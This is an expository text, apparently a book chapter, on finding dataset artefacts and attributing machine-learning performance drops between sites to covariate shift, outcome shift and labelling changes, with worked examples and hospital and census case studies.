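Suspicious words are easier to check than suspicious image features, because anyone can count how often a word occurs in each class, as Ribeiro and his co-authors did with "Posting". In *Bias and comparison framework for abusive language datasets*, Wich, Eder and colleagues (2021) built a procedure around such counts and applied it to five English and six Arabic datasets of online comments that people had labelled as abusive or neutral.

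The researchers draw the same number of documents from each dataset, reduce the labels to "neutral" and "abusive", and train a separate classifier on each dataset, starting from the same kind of pretrained language model. Each classifier then labels the test documents from every dataset, which shows how much performance it loses outside its own. To look for the reasons, they apply a version of SHAP that works with groups of words. Each document gets one explanation per classifier, and any differences between these explanations come from the classifiers' training data, apart from chance variation in training.

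Suppose that one classifier labels a harmless comment as abusive and that SHAP gives the word "Islam" a large share of the responsibility. Wich and colleagues use this example to show how the method could reveal a religious bias in a dataset, if the word occurs more often in its abusive class. Whether it does is a matter of counting. They rank the words of each class by pointwise mutual information,

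$$\mathrm{pmi}(w, c) = \log\frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

which is zero when the word $w$ is as common in class $c$ as in the dataset as a whole. If half of all documents are abusive, 2% contain the word, and 90% of those are abusive, the ratio is 0.018/0.01 = 1.8 and the score is 0.59.

Such a link often comes from how the documents were found. Many datasets begin with a search for certain keywords or hashtags, and if the search for abusive posts centred on one topic, the classifier learns to treat that topic as a sign of abuse. Collecting neutral posts about the same topic would remedy this.

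Other problems in these datasets are harder to see in word scores. If a few users wrote most of the abusive posts, the classifier can learn their style. Wich and colleagues check for this by counting posts per user. Some datasets contain only references to Twitter posts. Twitter removes abusive posts more often than others, so a team that downloads the posts later gets a different dataset, and attribution methods can't score the missing posts.

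A classifier can also perform poorly on another dataset because the two datasets define the label differently. If one team counts swearing as abuse and another counts only attacks on a group of people, a classifier trained on the first team's data will do badly on the second team's, even if both teams applied their definitions without mistakes. SHAP would correctly give high scores to swear words. The two teams would have to agree on what the label means before anyone could say which dataset needs correcting.

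### Searches that find nothing

All of these investigations were published because they found something, whereas a team that sees nothing strange in a disappointing model's saliency maps has little to publish. The known cases show that attribution can lead people to an artefact in a real dataset, but not how often it does, because nobody has counted the failures. Real datasets also come without a list of their defects, so even a successful search may have missed some. Measuring a detection rate requires experiments with artefacts inserted on purpose. Some types of data have also had little attention of any kind. *All I Hear is Noise* notes that systematic audits of clinical speech datasets remain limited.

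Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) reported a large negative result in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, published in November. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They asked whether a doctor could use a saliency map to tell that a particular prediction is wrong. For each map, they computed the share of the attribution that fell on the chest and divided it by the share of the image that the chest covers. A score of 1 means the attribution is spread evenly, and a higher score means it is concentrated on the chest.

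For the convolutional network, the median map score was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong positive findings. More than half of its positive findings in Hanoi were wrong, although nearly all of the maps were centred on the chest. The model's confidence was better than the map score at separating correct findings from wrong ones. Keeping only the more confident half of the Hanoi findings reduced the share of false ones from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest map scores reduced it to 50%. Adding the map score to an error detector based on confidence never improved its AUC by more than 0.011, and made the detector worse in Hanoi. Once confidence was taken into account, a concentrated map was a slight sign of error at the NIH but a sign of a correct finding in Hanoi.

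This does not contradict the earlier investigations, because Chapagai and colleagues judged single predictions with one summary number and did not look through the maps for a recurring artefact. A source tag would have lowered the score only if it lay outside the chest, and a difference in contrast might not have changed it. The study shows that a sensible-looking map is weak evidence that a prediction is right.

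It also contains performance gaps that no saliency map would explain. At Stanford, the convolutional network found fewer than 1% of the patients with edema (fluid in the lungs), compared with 42% at the NIH. It still ranked patients with edema above the others quite well, with an AUC above 0.82, but it missed most of them because the researchers had tuned the cut-off between "edema" and "no edema" on NIH data, and that cut-off was far too high for Stanford. In Hanoi, the average AUC was higher than at the NIH, 0.89 against 0.83 for the same ten findings. Chapagai and colleagues think this reflects better labels, because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH ones from written reports. If they are right, the results on the NIH test set understated the model's performance.

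Sometimes a model performs worse on a dataset because the patients are harder to diagnose. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (2024), Harkness, Frangi and colleagues trained ten COVID-19 models on 20,515 examinations from 25 British hospital centres, a far better collection than the early ones. The models performed about as well as radiologists on British patients but poorly on X-rays from a hospital in Granada. They routinely failed on mild cases and on patients who also had other lung diseases. Of the 426 positive X-rays from Granada, 76 showed no visible sign of COVID-19 and another 100 showed only mild disease. Those patients had tested positive, so their labels were correct, but their X-rays contained little or nothing for a model to detect.

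## Dividing a performance gap among its possible causes

The COVID-19 models that worked in Britain failed in Granada, where the data included many mild cases and perhaps also reflected different scanners and labelling habits. To say how many points of such a performance gap each cause accounts for, an investigator has to divide up that gap rather than a prediction.

### Attributing the error instead of the prediction

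Loss attribution uses the Shapley formula but defines $v(S)$ as the model's expected loss, rather than its expected output, when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature gets a negative score if it improved the prediction and a positive score if it made the prediction worse. Lundberg and colleagues used these scores to look for faulty inputs in operating-room records.

The scores for one patient add up to that patient's loss minus the loss expected with no features known. Averaging over the patients at hospital A and at hospital B, and subtracting, gives

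$$\bar L_B - \bar L_A = (b_B - b_A) + \sum_j \big(\bar\phi_j^B - \bar\phi_j^A\big)$$

where $\bar L$ is the average loss at a hospital, $b$ is the average loss with no features known, and $\bar\phi_j$ is the average loss attribution of feature $j$. Suppose age lowers the loss by 0.30 at both hospitals. It may be the most important feature for almost every patient, but the two averages cancel and age contributes nothing to the gap. If blood pressure lowers the loss by 0.10 at hospital A and raises it by 0.05 at hospital B, it contributes 0.15.

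Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, compared ordinary attributions with loss attributions on a US health survey. They trained a model to predict who would die, using the survey rounds from 1999 to 2008, and tested it on the rounds up to 2014. In the last two rounds, they changed body weight from kilograms to pounds. The ordinary attributions for weight kept roughly the same shape as in training, so the error was easy to miss. The loss attributions revealed it among people who died. In the model, a higher weight lowered the predicted risk of death, so the inflated weights made it underestimate these people's risk. Among survivors, the same error moved the predictions closer to the correct answer, and the loss attributions did not clearly reveal it.

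The researchers also found a change they had not introduced. The ordinary attributions for blood lead looked similar in both periods, but its loss attributions were much higher in the later one. They describe this as a covariate shift, but the scores show only that blood lead had become less helpful, which could also happen if its relationship to mortality had changed.

Loss attribution can even assign a performance gap caused by wrong labels to a feature that was recorded correctly. For example, a model might simply output one yes-or-no feature that hospitals A and B both record perfectly. At hospital A, half the patients have the feature, and the label always matches it. The model's error is 0% with the true feature values and 50% when each value is replaced with a random patient's, so the feature's loss attribution is −0.5. Hospital B is the same except that clerks enter one label in ten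 wrongly. The error there is 10% with the true values and still 50% with the random ones, so the attribution is −0.4. The entire 0.1 gap in error between the hospitals is therefore attributed to the feature.

Using another performance measure does not help with this. *Shapley value-based approaches to explain the quality of predictions by classifiers* (Pelegrina and Siraj, 2024) divides the AUC in a similar way, but also among the features. Studying changes in the predictions helps even less. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model's average prediction has changed, for example why a bank now approves more loans. It attributes the change to shifts in the make-up of the applicants, such as the share of working people who earn under $50,000. The method needs no labels, which makes it useful for early monitoring, but it cannot detect a change in the labels alone,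 because the predictions stay the same. The average prediction can also change for good reasons. For example, a hospital with sicker patients should get higher risk scores.

### Covariate shift, outcome shift and the order of changes

An investigator can attribute a performance gap to the labels only if the list of possible causes includes something other than features. The shortest such list has two causes, covariate shift and outcome shift. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) notes that economists have long divided income differences between groups in a similar way, using the 1973 Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

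Call the side where the model does well the source, $P$, and the other side the target, $Q$. Let $R_P(x)$ be the model's average loss on inputs like $x$ at the source, and $R_Q(x)$ its average loss on the same inputs at the target. Then

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{E_Q[R_P(X)] - E_P[R_P(X)]}_{\text{covariate shift}} + \underbrace{E_Q[R_Q(X) - R_P(X)]}_{\text{outcome shift}}$$

The covariate term measures the effect of switching from the source's mix of inputs to the target's while keeping the source's error rates. The outcome term measures the effect of then switching to the target's error rates while keeping the target's mix.

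Suppose there are only two kinds of case:

| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 80% of cases, 5% error | 20% of cases, 20% error | 8% |
| Target | 50% of cases, 5% error | 50% of cases, 30% error | 17.5% |

The gap is 9.5 points. With the target's mix and the source's error rates, the overall error would be 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 20 = 12.5%, so the change of mix adds 4.5 points and the higher error on hard cases adds the other 5. Changing the error rates first is equally valid but gives a different split. With the source's mix and the target's error rates, the overall error would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10%, so the higher error on hard cases adds 2 points and the change of mix adds 7.5.

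| | Points due to the mix | Points due to the outcome shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mix changes first | 4.5 | 5 |
| Outcome changes first | 7.5 | 2 |
| Shapley average | 6 | 3.5 |

The outcome shift is the larger cause in one order and a minor one in the other. The difference is 3 points that arise only because both things changed. The share of hard cases rose by 30 percentage points, and the error rate on hard cases rose by 10 points (0.3 × 10 = 3). Each order assigns all 3 points to whichever change comes last, while the Shapley average assigns half to each cause.

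*Who experiences large model decay and why?* uses the order in the formula, so it would report 4.5 and 5. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022), which studies changes in the outcome of a single case, argues that any such choice is arbitrary and prefers the Shapley average. One argument for a fixed order is that it takes less computation. According to *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), with eleven changing mechanisms, a single pass from causes to effects requires ten intermediate estimates, while Shapley values require 2,048.

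A cause's Shapley share is not necessarily the improvement a hospital would get by fixing that cause alone. If staff at the target brought the error on hard cases back down to 20% today, the overall error would fall from 17.5% to 12.5%, a gain of 5 points, compared with a Shapley share of 3.5. Restoring the old mix alone would gain 7.5 points, compared with a Shapley share of 6. Shapley shares are a fair way to divide responsibility for an existing gap, but somebody choosing what to fix first needs to know how much each repair would reduce the error now.

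The formula also assumes that $R_P(x)$ exists for every input that occurs at the target. If the source never saw children, nobody can say how well the model would have done on children there. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare error rates only on a shared distribution $S$, which concentrates on inputs that are common on both sides. With $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ for how common an input is at the source and the target, they use

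$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

and split the gap into three steps: from the source's mix to the shared mix, from the source's error rates to the target's on that shared mix, and from the shared mix to the target's. In the example above, the shared mix comes out at 68% easy and 32% hard cases, and the three steps add 1.8, 3.2 and 4.6 points (with rounding). The last step is where inputs that were rare or absent at the source do their damage, and a large figure there suggests collecting more of them. The method works only for measures that are averages over examples, which excludes the F1 score.

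A gap between two models on the same test data needs a different list of causes, because the inputs and labels are the same for both. *TRACE* (2026) examines why the error on old data changes when a developer replaces a model with one trained on newer data. It names four factors: how much the model changed, how much the training inputs shifted, and how much each of the two models overfits. Its formula is an inequality, so the four terms bound the size of the change but do not divide it exactly.

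### Distributions as players

"Covariate shift" is a crude diagnosis when the inputs include age, blood pressure and twenty laboratory tests. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, who are a different team from the one behind the shortcut detectives, offer a finer division. They start from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. The graph breaks the data into separate pieces:

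$$\mathcal D(V) = \prod_i \mathcal D\big(X_i \mid \text{parents}(X_i)\big)$$

Each piece describes how one variable depends on its direct causes. If age affects blood pressure and both affect the risk of death, the pieces are the distribution of age, the distribution of blood pressure at each age, and the risk of death for each combination of age and blood pressure. Zhang and colleagues use these pieces as the players in the Shapley game, instead of the features that SHAP uses.

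A coalition $C$ is a set of pieces that take their target form while all the others keep their source form. Its value is the resulting change in average loss:

$$\text{Val}(C) = \text{Perf}(\mathcal D_C) - \text{Perf}(\mathcal D_{\text{source}})$$

In the example with easy and hard cases, the empty coalition has a value of 0, the mix alone 4.5, the outcome alone 2, and both together 9.5. From these values, the Shapley formula assigns a share of 6 to the mix and 3.5 to the outcome.

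Most coalitions describe hypothetical settings, such as a hospital with the source's patients and the target's death rates, so there are no data from them. The researchers simulate each one by giving some source examples more weight than others. They obtain the weights from classifiers trained to distinguish source examples from target examples. Suppose one trains such a classifier on equal numbers of source and target examples, with the type of case as input. Hard cases make up 20% of the source and 50% of the target, so a hard case is 2.5 times as likely to come from the target as from the source. Weighting each hard source case by 2.5 and each easy one by 0.625 gives the source the target's mix of cases. The weighted error is 12.5%, as before.

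For a piece that depends on other variables, the method needs two classifiers. One sees only the parents of the variable, and the other sees the variable as well. The weight is the ratio of their odds:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{target} \mid X_i, \text{parents})}{P(\text{source} \mid X_i, \text{parents})} \Big/ \frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{parents})}{P(\text{source} \mid \text{parents})}$$

Hard cases that the model gets wrong make up 4% of the source and 15% of the target, so a classifier that sees both the label and the type of case should give odds of 3.75 that such a case comes from the target. Hard cases overall are 2.5 times as common in the target (50% against 20%). Dividing 3.75 by 2.5 gives 1.5, the ratio of the model's error rate on hard cases in the target (30%) to its rate in the source (20%).

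With perfect weights, the attributions have several useful properties. They add up to the whole gap (efficiency). A distribution gets zero if it did not change (the null-player property) or if its change never affects the loss. Attributions can be negative, since some shifts reduce the model's loss. Swapping source and target changes only the signs of the attributions.

Estimating the weights can introduce large errors. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation with one input and one outcome, where they could calculate the true share of the outcome shift, 0.169. With 5,000 samples and the type of classifier from their main experiments, the root-mean-square error of the estimate was about 0.17, as large as the share itself. With 50,000 samples it was about 0.04, but few hospitals have that many labelled examples from a new site. Partly for this reason, Feng and colleagues derive confidence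 intervals for their own decomposition. They show in simulations that intervals built on simpler estimates contain the true value less often than they should.

Measuring how far the data moved is no substitute for these calculations. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021), on which Zhang and colleagues build, scores each piece by its contribution to the change in the data. Suppose the outcome is $bX$ plus noise, the model predicts $aX$, and only the mean of $X$ changes, from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$, while its variance stays at $\sigma^2$. For squared error, the two methods give the inputs these scores:

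| Method | Score for the change in inputs |
|---|---|
| Contribution to the change in the data | $(\mu_2-\mu_1)^2 / 2\sigma^2$ |
| Contribution to the performance gap | $(b-a)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$ |

The score for the data does not contain $a$, so it is the same for a good model and a bad one. If the model has learned the right slope, $a = b$, then no shift in the inputs, however large, causes a performance gap. The other score is zero in that case, but the score for the data is not.

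As a baseline, the researchers also built a method from ordinary SHAP. It first uses a statistical test to find the distributions that differ between source and target. It then computes SHAP values for the model's predictions on the target data, averages their absolute values for each shifted feature, and rescales the averages so that they add up to the performance gap. Only the model's input features have SHAP values, so the method can't attribute any of the gap to the process that generates the labels or to variables outside the model. The rescaling hides this omission, because the listed features always account for the whole gap, even if they didn't contribute to it. Because the method uses absolute values, it also can't show that a shift improved performance.

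Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated attribute that was closely tied to the label in the source data. The model did not see the attribute but could infer it from two of its three inputs. When only the link between the attribute and the label changed, their method assigned the whole performance gap to that link, which the SHAP baseline could not do.

### The same gap from opposite causes

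The causal graph has to come from outside the data. Zhang and colleagues show why with a model that predicts $Y$ as $aX$, again with squared error, in two different worlds:

1. $Y$ causes $X$. The outcome $Y$ has mean $\mu_1$ and variance 1, and $X$ equals $Y$ plus noise. At the target, the mean of $Y$ becomes $\mu_2$.
2. $X$ causes $Y$. The input $X$ has mean $\mu_1$ and variance 1, and $Y$ equals $X$ plus noise. At the target, the mean of $X$ becomes $\mu_2$.

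In both worlds the gap is

$$(1-a)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

With $a = 0.5$ and a mean that rises from 0 to 2, the gap is exactly 1. All of it should be attributed to the distribution of $Y$ if $Y$ causes $X$, because only that distribution changed, and to the distribution of $X$ if $X$ causes $Y$. A formula that uses only the size of the gap cannot give both answers. In general, the direction of causation cannot be determined from the data without further assumptions.

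Splitting the data in the wrong direction can make correct labels look bad. Suppose a disease causes a shadow on the X-ray in 80% of patients who have it, and 10% of healthy people have a similar shadow. The disease affects 10% of patients at the source and 30% at the target, and nothing else differs. Of the patients with a shadow, 47% are then ill at the source and 77% at the target. An analyst who splits the data into how common shadows are and how often a shadow means disease will find a large outcome shift, and may suspect careless labelling. Splitting it instead into how common the disease is and how often it causes a shadow shows that only the frequency of the disease changed.

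*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) classifies shifts by whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. When the label causes the image, as a disease does, a change in how common the label is is a prevalence shift. When the image causes the label, because a person assigned the label by looking at the image, a change in how labels depend on images is an annotation shift. Annotation shift can result from a change in labelling policy or in the annotators' experience.

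### Real changes and labelling changes

Even a correctly measured outcome shift need not be a data problem. In the earlier example, the error on hard cases rose from 20% to 30%. Suppose the model answers "no disease" for all of them, so that its error is simply the share of hard cases with a positive label. There are at least two ways to get from 20% to 30%:

| | True disease rate | Healthy patients wrongly labelled positive | Recorded positive |
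|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Target, real change | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Target, labelling change | 20% | 12.5% | 30% |

Both versions of the target have the same inputs, recorded labels and model predictions, so every decomposition will give the same answer for both, an outcome shift with a Shapley share of 3.5 points. The model needs retraining in the version where it misses sick patients, but in the other version retraining would fit it to the labellers' mistakes.

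*Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) describes the general form of the difficulty. Let $T$ be a table of the probabilities that each true class ends up recorded as each other class. Then

$$p(\text{recorded label} \mid x) = T^{\top}\, p(\text{true label} \mid x)$$

and many combinations of error table and true labels give the same left-hand side. The paper gets a unique answer by assuming that the true labels are as clean as the data permit and that each class has some clear-cut examples. That is reasonable for photographs of cats and dogs, but less so for faint shadows on a lung.

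New labels can settle the cause of a performance gap when the existing labels are not enough. According to a theorem in *InstanT* (2023), three noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify the error table for an example, provided that each carries information about the true class. A hospital could do something similar by having several doctors independently reread a sample of the disputed X-rays. *Causality matters in medical imaging* warns that correcting an annotation shift may require tedious recalibration or partial relabelling.

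Knowing where the labels came from narrows the possible causes of an outcome shift. If pathologists assign every label from the same image the model gets, as Zhang and colleagues assume for their tumour data, an outcome shift points to a difference in how pathologists label. If the label records a death or a cancelled subscription, a real change is much more plausible. Feng and colleagues list other possible causes: a different definition of the outcome, measurement error, or a missing variable that helps predict the outcome.

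The part of the gap attributed to covariates is just as ambiguous, as in the music streaming example. Feng and colleagues note that a diagnosis can be more common in one group of patients because more of them have the disease, or because their doctors document it differently. Retraining may be suitable if more of them have the disease, but if the documentation differs, the hospital may need to change how it keeps its records.

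Diagnosis by elimination therefore needs care. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) examines why credit-risk models become worse at separating borrowers who default from those who repay. It tests whether a changed mix of borrowers or a covariate shift explains the decline, and attributes the rest to degradation of the model itself, consistent with a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. But the rest would also include the effect of any new rule for recording defaults, and any error in the earlier estimates.

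### What the methods assume

Zhang and colleagues state three main assumptions: the causal graph is known, the data include every variable in it, and every value that occurs at the target could also occur at the source.

The shares add up to the gap even when the graph is wrong, so the analyst gets no sign of the error. In a simulation where only the outcome shift was real, the method attributed none of the gap to the inputs when it used the correct graph. When the arrow was reversed, it divided the gap between both of the reversed graph's pieces. The researchers say this result may still be meaningful, although it is less compact. In another simulation, they ignored the arrows and treated each variable's overall distribution as a player, and the method wrongly attributed much of the gap to one of the inputs.

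*Who experiences large model decay and why?* says that the assumption of a known graph often fails in practice. Feng and colleagues avoid it by treating each explanation as a guess and asking how well it fits. They divide patients into groups by basic variables such as age and sex, and check whether a suspected shift reproduces the change in error in each group. Let $\Delta$ be the actual change in a group and $\Delta_s$ the change that the suspected shift would cause. The score is

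$$v(s) = 1 - \frac{E[(\Delta_s-\Delta)^2]}{E[\Delta^2]}$$

Suppose the error rises by 10 points for men and by 2 for women, in equal numbers. A suspected shift that would add 10 and 2 points scores 1, while one that would add 6 points to each group scores only 0.69, even though it produces the same average rise. In a simulation where one variable's distribution changed and a second variable changed only as a result, this measure correctly ranked the first variable higher, while the three rival methods attributed the gap to the second. One drawback is that a score gives the share of the pattern across groups that a shift explains, rather than the number of points it adds to the gap. Estimating the scores also usually takes a large dataset.

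A missing variable can make a covariate shift look like an outcome shift. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict who has a job, leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be better educated. Their decomposition attributed about three quarters of the drop to an outcome shift, because people with similar values in the remaining columns had different chances of having a job in the two states. The labels did not cause the drop. When the researchers added education and retrained the model, still using only West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

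Because the true disease is not recorded, the same assumption also rules out an obvious way to separate real changes from labelling changes. This would be to draw the true disease and the recorded label as two variables, with an arrow from the disease to the label, which would make labelling a player with its own share of the gap.

The source and target must overlap because the method relies on weights. If the source has no children, reweighting cannot add them, and the formula divides by zero. If it has only a few, each gets a large weight. A source with 20,000 adults and 300 children needs a weight of about 34 per child to match a target where half the patients are children, so a handful of unusual children could determine the result.

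Zhang and colleagues also assume that the pieces shift independently. But a hospital's new records system may change how staff enter both diagnoses and outcomes at once. The method would report these changes as two causes, each with its own share of the performance gap, and someone at the hospital would have to notice that both came from the new system.

Lack of overlap is a particular problem with data faults, because a fault often produces values that never occurred before. Suppose a billing system changes its code for direct debits from "DD" to "07". A classifier can then perfectly separate new direct-debit records from old ones, and reweighting the old records cannot produce a "07". An analyst who lists the codes in each dataset would find the fault at once.

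## Diagnosing performance drops in hospital and census records

Columns in a hospital record have names, and someone at the hospital usually knows how the values are recorded. A suspected problem with a column is therefore easier to check than a bright patch on a saliency map, which may have many explanations.

### Swapped rooms and blank fields in operating-room records

Lundberg and colleagues used loss attribution to look for faults in the records of 147,000 procedures at two large hospitals from June 2012 to May 2016. Their model takes 2,185 features, such as diagnosis codes, the operating room and words from free-text notes, and predicts how long the patient will spend in the room. This is a regression model, but loss attribution can divide its squared error among the features just as it divides a classifier's loss. The researchers trained the model on the first year of data and ran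 it on the next three years to simulate deployment.

Each feature had a monitoring plot, which tracked that feature's loss attribution over time. A rise above zero means the feature has begun to make the predictions worse.

They introduced one fault themselves. From a point about two-thirds of the way into the records, they relabelled operating room 6 as room 13 and room 13 as room 6. The model's total error did not reveal the swap because the two rooms host only a small share of all procedures. If that share were 4% and the swap raised the error in those rooms by a quarter, the total would rise by only 1%, which is easy to mistake for noise. However, the plot for room 6 moved from below zero to above zero at the swap. Counting how often each room appears would not detect the change if the two rooms were equally busy, because both counts would stay the same.

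Shortly after the simulated deployment began, a spike in the plot for general anaesthesia revealed a second fault, which nobody had planted. The procedures behind the spike all came from one hospital, and their field for the type of anaesthesia was blank. The researchers traced the blanks to a temporary configuration problem in the hospital's system. The software normally filled in "general anesthesia" when staff completed the note about putting the patient to sleep, but for a while the link between the note and the field was broken. The researchers had missed this when they cleaned the data.

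In the third case, the records were correct, but the procedure they described had changed. One feature marks ablation for atrial fibrillation, a treatment for an irregular heartbeat in which doctors use a catheter to destroy small areas of heart tissue. The feature lowered the error at first, gradually became less useful, and was making predictions worse by the end. Figures from the hospital's heart laboratory showed that these procedures had become much shorter around 2014. Doctors had begun using a balloon catheter that freezes the tissue and catheters that measure how firmly they touch the heart wall, and specialised technicians had cut the preparation time. The model needed more recent examples to reflect these changes.

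The plots for the blank field and the shorter procedures both show a feature that has started to harm the predictions. The blank field appears as a brief spike and the shorter procedures as a slow climb. The shape hints at the cause, but a hospital that switched to a faster technique overnight would also produce a sudden jump, so the researchers could tell the cases apart only by asking the hospital.

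They would also need a way to decide which plots to follow up. With 2,185 features, a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time would flag about 109 of them even if nothing had changed. The largest visible rise in the total error came when the model moved from its training data to new data. The researchers expected this, because models nearly always do better on the examples they learned from. They did not report filling in the blank fields and measuring the error again, so the blank fields' effect on the error is unknown.

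### The two stages of SHIFT

A problem in a small group of patients can go unnoticed in the same way as the swapped rooms. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* by Singh and colleagues presents SHIFT, a two-stage procedure for finding such problems. It first looks for a subgroup in which performance has fallen badly, then for variables that could explain the fall.

An investigator first chooses the smallest subgroup worth worrying about, such as 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable drop, $\tau$, such as 5 percentage points. The first stage then tests covariate shift and outcome shift separately. For outcome shift, the null hypothesis (the claim that a statistical test tries to reject) is that no sufficiently large subgroup $A$ has lost more than $\tau$:

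$$E_Q[R_Q(X) - R_P(X) \mid X \in A] \le \tau \quad \text{for every } A$$

As before, $R_P$ and $R_Q$ are the average losses on given inputs at the source and the target. If the test rejects this claim, at least one subgroup has a problem.

There are so many possible subgroups that some will look bad by chance in any dataset. SHIFT therefore splits the data in two. On one part, it estimates both losses for every kind of input and collects the inputs where the loss seems to have risen by more than $\tau$. It then tests only that subgroup on the other part, where a subgroup that looked bad by chance will usually look normal.

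In the second stage, the investigator proposes candidate explanations, each of which involves only a few variables $s$. For outcome shift, the candidate is that a patient's new risk depends on the old risk and on the variables in $s$, and on nothing else. If $s$ is age, two patients of the same age who had the same risk at the source must also have the same risk at the target. Let $R_s$ be the average loss that would result. The null hypothesis is now

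$$E_Q[R_Q(X) - R_s(X) \mid X \in A] \le \tau \quad \text{for every } A$$

The formula is the same except that $R_s$ replaces $R_P$, but this reverses what a rejection means. The first null hypothesis is that nothing serious has happened, so rejecting it is evidence that something serious has. The second is that the candidate accounts for the drop to within $\tau$, so rejecting it rules the candidate out. SHIFT flags the candidates it could not rule out.

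Suppose a subgroup's error has risen by 12 points and the tolerance $\tau$ is 5 points. A change involving age would produce 9 points of the rise, leaving 3, which is within the tolerance, so SHIFT flags age. A change involving blood pressure would produce 2 points and leave 10 unexplained. With plenty of data, the test rejects blood pressure. With few patients, the estimate of 10 might have a standard error of 4. The estimate is 5 points above the tolerance, which is then not enough to reject blood pressure at the usual 5% level, so SHIFT flags it too.

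A flag can therefore mean that a variable explains the drop well or that the dataset is too small to tell. Singh and colleagues designed the tests this way to avoid missing a cause. In large samples, if one of the candidates is the true shift, SHIFT will flag it at least 95% of the time. They acknowledge that the tests are likely to flag more variables than necessary, and they leave a human expert to determine which are the real cause.

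Unlike the method of Zhang and colleagues, the procedure also does not need a complete causal graph. It still needs the right candidate on the list, and if it rejects every candidate, the investigator has to think of others.

### Simulated shifts

Singh and colleagues first tested SHIFT on simulated data with ten variables, in which the outcome changed only for a subgroup of 7.8% and overall accuracy fell by half a point. SHIFT detected the problem in 56% of simulated datasets, compared with 26% and 6% for two general tests of whether distributions differ. When the change was a covariate shift instead, SHIFT detected it in 94% of datasets and the other two tests in 0% and 46%. It was less reliable at identifying members of the affected subgroup, with an accuracy of 74% for the outcome shift and 42% for the covariate shift. Because SHIFT missed the outcome shift nearly half the time, a negative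 result with 2,000 examples from each side of the comparison is weak evidence that no subgroup has shifted.

Two further simulations tested the second stage. In the first, the outcome's link to one of four variables weakened a lot and its link to another weakened slightly. Accuracy fell from 83.8% to 77.9%, and SHIFT flagged only the variable whose link had weakened a lot. In the second, the distributions of two variables changed, but only one change had much effect on the model's errors. SHIFT flagged only that variable, while three rival tests, which check only whether distributions changed, flagged both.

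### Health insurance in Nebraska and Louisiana

The first real case uses the 2018 American Community Survey, a large US household survey. A neural network trained on data from Nebraska residents to predict who has public health insurance was 13.7 percentage points less accurate in Louisiana. Public insurance was also about twice as common in Louisiana, covering 40.4% of people compared with 19.9% in Nebraska.

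The first stage of SHIFT found that both covariate shift and outcome shift had lowered performance. The subgroup affected by the outcome shift made up about half of the Louisiana data, and performance on it fell by 19.4 points. The people SHIFT singled out included the unemployed and those whose parents were outside the labour force. In the second stage, Singh and colleagues sorted the 34 columns into five groups, and the tests flagged demographic columns for both kinds of shift.

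Ordinary feature attributions would have pointed to different columns to check first. By average SHAP importance, the network relied most on income (0.244) and education (0.186), while sex, the highest-ranking demographic column, scored 0.072. But the columns a model relies on most are not necessarily the ones whose relationship to the outcome has changed.

The researchers then used data from 2,000 Louisiana residents to repair the model in different ways. The table gives the AUC as a percentage.

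| Model | Everyone | Group in which the original did badly | Group that full retraining harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.2 | 59.0 | not given |
| Retrained for everyone on all columns | 73.0 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Updated with demographic columns, for the affected group only | 74.8 | 67.7 | 66.4 |

The targeted update did best in every column, but the evidence for its advantage is weak. The 95% intervals of the two repaired models overlap for all groups combined (71.0 to 75.0 and 72.8 to 76.8), and the estimates for the group in the last column are very imprecise (24.6 to 59.2 and 46.8 to 83.6).

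The improvement is also weak evidence that the demographic columns were the cause. A rival method had flagged only employment columns, and an update with those columns also reached 73.0, the same as retraining on everything. Any sensible update that uses Louisiana data is likely to help a model trained only on Nebraska data. Singh and colleagues consider the drop unsurprising, because insurance in the United States depends on employment, and incomes and insurance rates differ between the two states. They do not suggest that anyone recorded the data wrongly.

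### A count of emergency visits that two hospitals extracted differently

The second case did uncover a recording problem. A tree-based model was trained on data from an academic hospital to predict whether patients with heart failure would return to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days of discharge. Its accuracy fell by 6.1 points when it was applied at a safety-net hospital, which treats patients whether or not they can pay.

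SHIFT again found drops from both kinds of shift. One subgroup, patients with many emergency visits, made up 41.8% of the safety-net patients and lost 15.4 points. For the second stage, the researchers sorted the 27 columns into four groups, and the strongest candidate for both kinds of shift was the group for hospital encounters. That group contained only one column, the number of emergency visits, so they knew which field to check. They found that the two hospitals had extracted it differently.

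A changed field definition can cause both kinds of shift at once. If one hospital counts emergency visits over the past year and another counts them over the past five, the second hospital's counts will be higher, which is a covariate shift. A count of three will also mean a less urgent case there, which is an outcome shift in the recorded data. Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that when the same variable shows both shifts, its definition may have changed.

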